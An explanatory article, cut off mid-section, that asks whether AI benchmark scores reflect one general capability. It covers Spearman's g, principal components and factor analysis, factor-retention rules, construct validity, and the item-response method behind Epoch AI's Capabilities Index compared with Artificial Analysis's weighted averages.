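# Can AI benchmark scores be combined into one measure of general capability, and is an AGI benchmark missing or only disputed?

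## How correlated test scores become one factor

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare models. The tasks might be graduate-level science questions, programming jobs, or the routine work of a bank's service desk. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Some researchers therefore combine many scores into a single number per model, as the research group Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index.

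Do AI benchmark scores combine into one measure of general capability, or does the combined score track something else, such as a model's size, its release date or the skills its developers chose to train? And does the field lack a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability, or does it have such tests but no agreement on them? Both questions involve a statistical method that psychologists developed for human test scores more than a century ago.

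### Models in rows, benchmarks in columns

The analysis starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. A set of benchmarks analysed together is called a battery. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) built such a table from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs every model through the same procedure. On 6 July 2026 the leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a base model at one reasoning setting. Only 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks that Zhu kept. Missing scores are normal. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from published reports and outside evaluations, and more than half of the cells in the resulting table were empty.

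A benchmark can have a score for every model and still be of little use if it is saturated, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and it no longer separates them. Krakauer puts the danger zone above 90% and uses the standard deviation of scores among models of about the same date to measure how well a benchmark separates them. As that spread shrinks towards zero, little variation remains to correlate with other scores. Developers then move to harder tests, on which the older models have no scores, so two analyses a few years apart may share hardly any benchmarks.

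The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. An r of 1 means that models' scores on two benchmarks fall exactly on a rising straight line, and an r of 0 means that the scores have no linear relation. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every pair of tests in a battery correlates positively. All 66 pairs in Zhu's battery are positive, with an average of 0.79. Krakauer reports that all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks are positive, with coefficients from 0.42 to 0.96. A positive manifold is a weak condition, though. Krakauer accepts any coefficient above zero from as few as five models. Elsewhere in the same data, the programming test HumanEval correlates with the knowledge test MMLU-Pro at 0.04, which counts as positive but can't be distinguished from zero with a sample of 39 models.

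### Spearman's school table

The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in children. *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) compared boys' standing in four school subjects at a preparatory school with their musical ability and a laboratory measure of how finely they could tell two tones apart.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
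| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The sample was tiny (the pitch figures rest on 22 boys who took music lessons), but Spearman noticed that every correlation in the table is positive, even those between Latin and Greek and tone discrimination. The correlations also shrink in an almost regular order from the top left to the bottom right, so a subject that correlates strongly with one neighbour correlates strongly with the rest. He took this pattern as a sign that all the activities draw on a common source, each to a different degree. After correcting for measurement error, he put the ratio of this common influence to the influence specific to each activity at 99 to 1 for classics, 49 to 51 for music and 19 to 81 for judging weights.

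The general factor, or g, comes from this common source. It is a single variable that accounts for what all the tests in a battery share. Spearman cautiously described the source as "one fundamental function (or group of functions)" and left its nature for later work. The qualification in parentheses matters because a group of functions that always act together would produce the same correlations as one function.

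### From scores to the first principal component

Modern analysts usually begin with a method that needs no theory of ability at all. They first put the benchmarks on a common footing, because the raw scales do not match: Zhu's table mixes percentages of correct answers with an Elo rating, which comes from head-to-head comparisons as in chess, and with a score that deducts points for false statements. For each benchmark they compute

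z = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation.

Every benchmark now has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the total variance of K benchmarks is K. The scores no longer show absolute performance. A z of 0 means average among the models in this table, so adding ten weak models would raise all the others relative to the average.

The next step is to compute the correlation matrix R, which has K rows and K columns. Each cell holds the correlation between two benchmarks, and the diagonal holds 1s because every benchmark correlates perfectly with itself.

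The analyst then looks for the most informative weighted sum of the z-scores:

c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K z_K, with the squared weights adding up to 1.

The first principal component is the sum c whose weights give it the largest possible variance across the models. These weights form an eigenvector of R, which means that multiplying the list of weights w by R only rescales it, so R × w = λ × w. The scaling number λ is the eigenvalue, and it equals the component's variance. A matrix of K benchmarks has K eigenvalues that add up to K, so the first component's share of the total variance is the largest eigenvalue divided by K.

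Krakauer analyzes 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The first eigenvalue of the benchmarks' correlation matrix is 4.50 out of a total of 5, so one component accounts for 90% of the variance in the standardized scores. The second eigenvalue is only 0.35.

A benchmark's loading measures how strongly it is related to a component or factor. The loading is usually the correlation between the two, which for a component is the weight multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. Krakauer uses "loading" for the weights themselves, which run from 0.44 to 0.46. Under the usual definition, the same five benchmarks have loadings of about 0.93 to 0.98, so a reader comparing loadings across papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

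### Twelve benchmarks that all correlate at 0.79

A simplified battery shows where the large percentages come from. Suppose that K benchmarks all correlate with one another at the same value r. Each row of R then contains a single 1 and K − 1 copies of r. Give every benchmark the same weight, and multiplying by R rescales the weights by the row total, 1 + (K − 1)r. That is the largest eigenvalue whenever r is positive. Any set of weights that adds up to zero gets rescaled by 1 − r instead, which supplies the other K − 1 eigenvalues. Hence

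share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K.

For K = 12 tests with a correlation of r = 0.79 between every pair, the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69. Its share of the total variance is 9.69 ÷ 12, or about 81%. The other eleven eigenvalues are 0.21 each.

Zhu found a first eigenvalue of 9.53 in the real battery, or 79.4% of the variance. This is slightly less than the formula gives for an average correlation of 0.79. When correlations are unequal, the first component's share is at least what the formula gives for their average. The 0.79 is an average of rank correlations, but the component comes from ordinary correlations, which must therefore average slightly less. An average correlation of about 0.79 among twelve benchmarks already implies that one component will hold around four fifths of the variance, so the 79.4% summarizes the correlations and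 adds no independent evidence for a general ability.

Under the formula, the share also depends on the number of tests, which makes shares from different batteries hard to compare. At r = 0.3, the share is 44% for five tests, 36% for twelve and 31% for fifty. Even five unrelated tests give a share of 20%. Krakauer compares the 90% for language models with the 40–60% typical of human test batteries. The gap is real, but part of any such gap can come from a difference in the number of tests.

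The correlations can also come partly from the choice of test-takers. Other researchers had found almost no correlation between mental tests and course marks among Columbia University students. Spearman pointed out that the students had already been selected for ability, so they differed less from one another, which lowers correlations. Likewise, a table that mixes weak and strong models will show higher correlations than a table of models with similar ability. If the average correlation between twelve benchmarks were 0.4 among the similar models, the first component would account for 45% of the variance, with no change to any benchmark.

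The derivation uses no facts about models, skills or minds. In Spearman's example, two people's fortunes will correlate if both own shares in the same stock. In one of his groups, the correlation between keenness of the senses and intelligence was −0.25, but it became +0.41 once he corrected for measurement error and held age constant. He thought the group was too small to prove much, but it shows that a third variable can even reverse the sign of a correlation. For AI models, such variables can include size, release date and developers' priorities, and the correlation matrix looks the same whichever of them produced it. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychological g, a single capacity that causes the scores to move together, from psychometric g, the first component as a statistical regularity, which is all that a large first eigenvalue establishes.

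### The common-factor model

To get from a summary to an explanation, an analyst has to assume something about how scores arise. Spearman's assumption, in modern form, is

score = loading × factor + specific part + error.

The factor is a latent variable, which means that analysts don't observe it but infer it from the scores it is supposed to explain. Each model has one value of the factor. Each benchmark has its own loading, specific part (any skill that only that benchmark in the battery requires) and random error. Analysts assume that the specific parts and errors are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other.

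The correlation between two benchmarks therefore equals the product of their loadings. Spearman's table fits this quite well. Loadings of 0.96 for classics and 0.65 for music imply a correlation of 0.62, and he observed 0.63. Pitch has a loading of 0.67, which implies a correlation of 0.43 with music, and he observed 0.40. When subjects are listed in order of their loadings, these products decline regularly across the table, as Spearman's correlations do.

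Separating the specific part from the error requires repeated measurement, and analysts usually group the two together as a benchmark's uniqueness. Spearman demonstrated the separation with a man and a woman who each shot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, but the man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives about 1, the true correlation between the two series of aims. Noise in a test lowers all its correlations, so a noisy benchmark can look more distinctive than it is.

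Principal components and common factors often give similar numbers, and many writers treat them as interchangeable. The textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* distinguishes them with an artificial example in which one factor with known loadings produces the correlations among six tests. It then applies each method to try to recover those loadings.

| Test | True loading | Loading from first component | Loading from factor analysis |
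|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Share of total variance | 45% | 52% | 45% |

Factor analysis recovers the true loadings. The component slightly understates the loading of the strongest test and overstates those of the other five, by as much as 0.10 for the two weakest. This happens because a component must also fit the diagonal of the correlation matrix, which includes variance that each test shares with no other, whereas a factor must account only for the correlations between tests. The difference nearly disappears in a large, tightly correlated battery. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the component's share of the variance exceeds the factor's by (1 − r) ÷ K, which is less than two percentage points for twelve benchmarks correlated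 at 0.79.

The conceptual difference remains however many tests the battery includes. A component is a consequence of the scores and can be computed exactly from them, whereas a factor is a supposed cause of the scores. A model's value on the factor can only be estimated, because more than one set of factor values fits the same correlations. A good fit does not prove that the factor causes the scores, since the loadings are calculated from the same correlation matrix as before.

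Percentages in this literature also have different denominators. Zhu reports that the first component accounts for 79.4% of all the variance, and that the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the variance that three factors explain jointly. The second figure would have been 100% by construction if Zhu had extracted only one factor.

### How many factors to keep

A battery of twelve benchmarks has twelve eigenvalues, and the analyst has to decide how many of them matter. *Risky Business*, a study of how often analysts get this wrong, calls it the most important decision in factor analysis. The three most popular procedures for making it all use the eigenvalues.

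Under the eigenvalue-above-one rule, or Kaiser rule, the analyst keeps each component that holds more variance than a single standardised test. A scree plot graphs the eigenvalues in descending order, and the analyst keeps those before the point where the line flattens out. In parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, the analyst generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a real eigenvalue only if it exceeds nearly all the random eigenvalues of the same rank, commonly 95% of them.

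All three methods give one factor for Zhu's battery. The first eigenvalue, 9.53, is far above its random threshold of 1.79, while the second, 0.91, is below both 1 and its random threshold of 1.57. But on the same scores, a four-factor model does best by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra parameter. Zhu discounts that result, arguing that when tests are this tightly correlated, the criterion will keep factors that carry very little shared variance.

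However, parallel analysis can retain only one factor even when the scores have a good deal of further structure, because a strong first component makes it harder for later ones to pass. Here the first component leaves only 2.47 of the 12 units of variance for the remaining eleven. The second component would need 1.57 of those units, nearly two thirds, to pass. It actually takes more than a third, about four times an even share.

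Disagreement about the number of factors is old, and the answer depends on what the analyst counts as a factor worth having. On a classic set of 24 mental ability tests, *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* finds that the scree plot strongly supports either one factor or four, while parallel analysis supports four. Another criterion in the chapter gives one factor if each test may depend on only one ability, and four if it may depend on two or three.

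The rules have known defects too. The chapter is most critical of the Kaiser rule, which in practice tends to give about one factor for every three tests, whatever their structure. People can disagree about where the line bends in a scree plot. Parallel analysis retains factors more readily in large samples, because the eigenvalues of random data shrink as rows are added. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, a simulation study, found that parallel analysis works well when common factors strongly influence the tests and badly when their influence is weak. The chapter recommends running several methods and trying to understand why their results differ.

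### Construct validity

Even if the rules agree on one factor, researchers still have to show that it measures general capability. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers tend to skip this step and report a score on a mathematics benchmark as if it were mathematical ability. The score can misrepresent that ability when test questions have leaked into a model's training data, when the answer key contains mistakes, or when changing the names in an arithmetic problem changes the score. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

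Psychologists look for two kinds of evidence in the correlations. Convergent validity means that tests of the same concept agree, so two mathematics benchmarks should rank models in much the same order. Discriminant validity means that a test agrees less with tests of other concepts, so a mathematics benchmark should correlate more with other mathematics benchmarks than with a test of following instructions. In a battery with a strong positive manifold, convergent evidence is plentiful but discriminant evidence is hard to find. Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid or practical work, such as professional assignments and banking workflows, but they correlate with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. A high correlation between two of them is therefore poor evidence that they measure economic usefulness in particular.

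According to Kearns, averaging many separate measurements of mathematical reasoning should cancel out the flaws in each benchmark. That holds for flaws that differ from one benchmark to the next. But if leaked questions or practice on exam-style problems raise a model's score on every mathematics benchmark, averaging removes none of the distortion. If some models benefit more than others, the benchmarks will also correlate more strongly, which an analyst could easily mistake for better convergent validity.

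## The case for a single capability number

Most people who use a capability index care less about construct validity than about comparing models released years apart, such as one from 2023 and one from 2026. No single benchmark lets them do this, because a benchmark separates only models that score in the middle of its range, and new models soon score above that. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. New benchmarks are often so hard that every model fails them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives an example of each problem. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable than GPT. OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous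 word in a sentence refers to.

Missing scores also make the comparison harder. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible scores, even after dropping every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Averaging each model's available scores would penalise models tested only on hard benchmarks.

Supporters of a capability index argue that statistical methods can correct for the difficulty of the tests each model took. They also argue that results from different benchmarks agree closely enough that one number per model loses little information.

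### The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, developed the method that Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The equation is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, C − D is zero and the expected score is 50%. The score approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below.

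Ho and colleagues wanted the simplest workable relation between capability and benchmark score. They start by assuming that a score rises in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100%, and they use an S-curve because they expect the line to bend gradually at either end. Real benchmarks differ slightly from this curve because guessing gets a model 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in an answer key can hold even a perfect model below 100%.

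The slope, α, reflects how widely the tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a narrow range of capability, and α is large. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a small α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

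| Benchmark | Slope α | Expected score at ECI 140 | At ECI 145 | At ECI 150 | ECI points from a score of 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 49% | 59% | about 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 48% | 72% | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its own difficulty, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

The equation comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of models that place test-takers' ability and test difficulty on one scale. Educational testers developed IRT to compare students who had sat different exams. IRT usually uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score because results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. They point out that this makes the index depend partly on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If someone split a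 benchmark in half and entered each half separately, its questions would count for about twice as much.

### How overlapping models link the tests

Ho and colleagues estimate every C, D and α together by having a computer search for the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. There are 255 unknowns (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes) and 1,324 scores from which to estimate them. The original method minimises the sum of squared differences between predicted and recorded scores, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values.

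This joint fit can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 0.1. Model X took only the old one and scored 50%. Model Z took only the new one and also scored 50%. Model Y took both, scoring 80% on the old and 20% on the new. At this slope, the gap between scores of 50% and 80% is 13.9 points of capability, so Y is 13.9 points above X. The gap between 20% and 50% is the same size, so Z is 13.9 points above Y. Z is therefore nearly 28 points above X, although their scores are identical.

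An early version of the ECI, which covered 147 models and 39 benchmarks, contains real links of this kind. In Epoch AI's published data, Meta's Llama 2-70B scored 70% on GSM8K (school-level word problems), and GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for a mathematics competition). Several other models have scores on both tests. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-4o mini 91% and 7%, and Llama 3.1-8B 82% and 3%. Epoch AI used these scores and those from the other benchmarks to put Llama 2-70B at 117 and GPT-5 at 150 on the ECI.

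The three links between GSM8K and the competition papers are imprecise, however, because scores of 1% and 3% show that the papers are much harder but not how much harder. Most of that information has to come from benchmarks of intermediate difficulty. Ho and colleagues see the same weakness in their estimates for the newest benchmarks. Almost every model does badly on them, so their difficulty is poorly known and probably overestimated. A link can also mislead when the linking model has unusual strengths. If Y's developers had trained it specifically for the new test, that test would look easier than it is and Z would look weaker. Using many linking models reduces this error only if their strengths differ.

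### Two anchors and a range of plausible values

The equation depends only on the product α(C − D), so predicted scores stay the same if we add ten to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. The scores therefore can't fix the scale by themselves, and someone has to choose a starting point and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150. Because these two values are fixed, they have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. An ECI of 140 is halfway between the two anchor models. An ECI has meaning only through such comparisons, and the scale has no maximum.

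Epoch AI has since replaced the least-squares fit with Bayesian estimation, which produces a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of a single best one. The published ECI is the average of a model's range, and it comes with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the model's capability if the statistical model is right. Each benchmark has its own level of noise. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores nearer the ends are weak evidence of its capability. The index used 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The calculation does not use release date, training compute or developer.

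The index also has versions for particular fields. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the general index's benchmark difficulties and slopes but re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in that field alone. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160, but less well elsewhere. A third version, for cybersecurity, needed 34 additional benchmarks because the general index contains almost none in that field. So a model could improve greatly at hacking with little effect on its general ECI.

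### From two scores to a capability gap

Turning the equation around gives the capability that a score implies:

C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α.

For two models that took the same benchmark, the difficulty cancels out:

C₁ − C₂ = [ln(score₁ ÷ (1 − score₁)) − ln(score₂ ÷ (1 − score₂))] ÷ α.

Suppose one model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and another scores 25%. The natural logarithm of 0.72 ÷ 0.28 is 0.94, and that of 0.25 ÷ 0.75 is −1.10. Dividing the difference, 2.04, by ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 gives a gap of 9.7 ECI points. The table above shows a gap of 10 points for these scores, from ECI 140 to 150, because its figures are rounded. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, the same scores would imply a gap of about 25 points.

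The capability gain needed to raise a score by ten percentage points also depends on the starting score. On ARC-AGI, going from 50% to 60% requires 1.9 points of capability, while going from 89% to 99% requires 11.9. The second figure is uncertain because a few lucky answers or errors in the answer key could account for much of it. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about noise, a score of 99% gives an estimate of a model's capability that is about five times less precise than a score of 50% on the same benchmark. For this reason, the index never relies on one score, and the fit gives more influence to benchmarks on which a model's score is not close to 0% or 100%.

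Epoch AI intends a step from 100 to 110 on its scale to be as impressive, in theory, as a step from 140 to 150. The scale could rank models correctly even if equal steps were not equally impressive.

### A plain weighted average

Artificial Analysis, the firm whose leaderboard Zhu used, publishes a simpler number. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each contribute a quarter, divided unevenly among their tests. A test built around office projects that last several weeks counts for 15% of the index, and one on automating routine business software counts for 5%. The firm converts the Elo rating from the office test by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so that it lies between 0 and 1 like the other scores.

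The index is calculated without a latent variable, and anyone with the nine scores can check it. A ten-point gain on a test with a weight of 15% raises a model's index by 1.5 points, whether the model went from 5% to 15% or from 85% to 95%. Linking is unnecessary because the firm runs all nine tests itself.

The drawback is that the number depends on which tests the index includes. If the index replaces a test that has a weight of 10%, and a model that scored 90 on the old test scores 20 on the harder new one, the model's index score drops by seven points although the model is the same. Such changes are frequent. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index, which upgraded three evaluations, removed another and gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Version 4.0 had already replaced tests that the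 leading models had mastered, and VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the best models scored 50 or below on the new scale. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that a difference between scores from two versions may come from the tests as well as from the models.

The ECI assigns a harder benchmark a higher difficulty, so its equation already predicts low scores for older models, and those scores barely change the models' capability estimates. Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so new data always shift the existing estimates slightly, but the series does not restart.

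### A summary or a cause

Artificial Analysis calls its index a "helpful synthesis", and it also publishes indexes for individual professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives agentic knowledge work 30% of the weight in the finance and accounting index, and bases the weights on how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks. An accountant may find those weights more or less useful, but they can't be false. Similarly, statisticians build a consumer price index by choosing a basket of goods and reporting what it costs, and the index summarizes prices without causing them.

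Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and says it is designed to capture "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". On that reading, C represents something in the model that produces its scores. This implies two things that a plain average does not, and researchers can check both. Two models with the same C should have the same expected score on every benchmark, so any differences between their scores should look like noise. Models' scores on a new benchmark should also be predictable before anyone adds it to the index.

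Even if the stronger claim is wrong, the equation can still summarise scores while allowing for difficulty, which is all that several uses require. Ho and colleagues used their estimates to look for a change in the pace of progress and found a break in April 2024, after which the leading models improved 1.95 times as fast as before. Because the method gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations with steady progress, they treat it as a way to flag possible accelerations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* later combined the ECI with three other measures and concluded that progress had sped up, seemingly with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It adds that the speed-up may be weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic's system cards (the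 safety and performance reports that accompany its models) have included a version of the index since Claude Mythos Preview, with internal benchmarks added. Those values are not interchangeable with the public ones because they rest on different tests.

### How closely benchmarks agree

The argument that one number loses little rests on correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI selected 17 benchmarks such that every pair had at least five models in common, and computed a rank correlation for each pair. Rank correlations compare only the order of the models, which avoids assuming that scores on two benchmarks rise together in a straight line. The median was 0.73. Epoch AI then sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (The description of the method gives 15 benchmarks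 and has the last two figures the other way round, which is presumably a slip.)

Supporters point to the small gap between correlations across categories (0.68) and correlations within them (0.79). If mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities, the gap should be much larger. The individual correlations are unreliable, though. When two benchmarks share five models, unrelated rankings would correlate at 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering many years of models will agree more, because models far apart in time rank in the same order on almost any test. Its data on time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Another benchmark in the set covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for disagreement.

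The ECI has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks in this analysis. This is weak support for a single capability number, because each benchmark helps determine the index. The lowest correlation, 0.46, is more informative because it means the ECI is a poor guide to which models do well on at least one benchmark.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied far more models. They started with 3,862 from the public repository Hugging Face, but many were near copies of one another. They kept 591 after removing models with very similar scores, or with similar names and the same size. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, which are reasoning with unfamiliar problems, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. Every pair of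 tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

The four abilities did not show up as separate factors. The planned model, with a general factor above the four, produced negative variances, which are impossible. A single factor alone also fitted badly, although parallel analysis had recommended it. The model that Ilić and Gignac accepted has a general factor behind all 12 tests and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and it allows three pairs of tests to correlate for reasons other than these factors. The general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in human studies. A composite of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions had the highest loading on it, 0.96. Scores on the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in an AI model.

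Part of the gap between models and people comes from the tests. A language model doesn't get tired, so its tests can be very long, which reduces random error and raises correlations. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure. The battery was also narrow. Nine of the 12 tests draw their questions from one knowledge benchmark, MMLU. Three of these, composites on law and ethics, health and miscellaneous facts, correlate at 0.98 to 0.99, so they are nearly one test counted three times, which inflates any general factor. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the battery lacks spatial tests, so they call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence".

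Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac and E. T. Szodorai had argued earlier that a test of intelligence needs novel problems. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text, so a high score may reflect expertise acquired in training. After IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a stricter test, in which a machine would take a new set of IQ tests and its makers could not supply data or algorithms for them. Ilić and Gignac think that current models may partly meet that standard, because developers know that they should not train on benchmark questions. As evidence against the intelligence reading, they cite models' uneven ability to generalise and their errors on problems that most people find easy. The correlations are consistent with both readings, because measures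 of achievement can also produce a general factor, as they did in Spearman's table, which consisted largely of school marks.

A third analysis, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), used newer and harder tests, with scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis again supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The 75% is close to Zhu's 79.4%, but this is only partly a replication because both studies took their scores from the same leaderboard.

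Haznitrama and colleagues are more critical of existing benchmarks than supporters of an index are, because they think many benchmarks measure the same thing. They therefore adapted three tests from neuropsychology and gave them to ten models. The average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which is evidence for a general capability that extends beyond the standard benchmarks. But one component, a set of visual pattern puzzles known as Raven's matrices, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard average. Ten models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but the result is a reason to doubt that every new test will correlate with the standard benchmarks.

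Whether a factor that accounts for 75% of the variance in a benchmark's scores "loses little" depends on the use. The errors in predicting scores from that factor have half the standard deviation of the scores themselves. That is good enough to tell a leading model from one two years older, but it may be useless for choosing among the three best current models.

### What the index predicts and where it fails

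Ho and colleagues tested their single number more directly by comparing the scores it predicts with the scores that models obtained. On average, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The fit had already used these scores, so the test measures how well the number describes existing results more than how well it predicts new ones.

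A comparison with METR's time horizons comes closer to an outside check. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, then used it to predict the rest, with an R² of 0.85. When they used individual benchmarks instead of the combined estimate, the median R² was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. Capability and time horizons both rise with release date, so some of the agreement would appear between any two measures of progress. But scores on single benchmarks rise too, and most of them predicted less well, which suggests that combining the tests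 adds information.

The errors are large for some models. In the early ECI data, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Falcon-180B both have a capability of about 114, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 84% on GSM8K and Falcon-180B scored 54%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is a specialised programming model, and Epoch AI says highly specialised models may receive a low ECI even if they are very capable in their own field. Developers can also train towards particular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are. Companies that report only flattering results introduce a further bias, which Epoch AI tries to limit by running its own evaluations and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

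Other prediction errors vary by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Another analysis of nearly the same data found a second component on which Claude models stand out.

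Ho and colleagues concede in a section heading that "AI capabilities cannot be fully described by a single number". They chose one number to see whether the simplest version of the method would be informative, and they defend it as a good predictor of most scores. They suggest versions with several dimensions as future work. They see the errors on coding and image tests as weak evidence that companies optimise for different things, with Anthropic putting more effort into code and Google DeepMind into images.

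## The case that the general factor is a by-product of how models are built

One number can predict most of a model's scores without measuring anything inside the model. Psychologists have argued since Spearman's day about whether a factor that predicts people's test scores measures something inside them. Most accept a general factor (g) as a description of how human test scores correlate, according to *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, but they still disagree about what it means. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* calls g "reflective" if it is a real attribute that causes people's test performance, and "formative" if it is only a consequence of that performance.

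The causal reading also infers a process within each individual from differences between individuals. A factor comes from comparing many people, but *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* points out that the theory of general intelligence treats it as a process within each person. For AI, the same inference goes from "models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at coding" to "a model has one ability that it uses for both", but the second statement can be false even when the first is true.

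### Correlation through shared skills

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a model in which test scores correlate although no general ability exists. In this model, the mind has many small, independent elements, called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same bonds. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes a version in which a test item is equally likely to draw on any bond.

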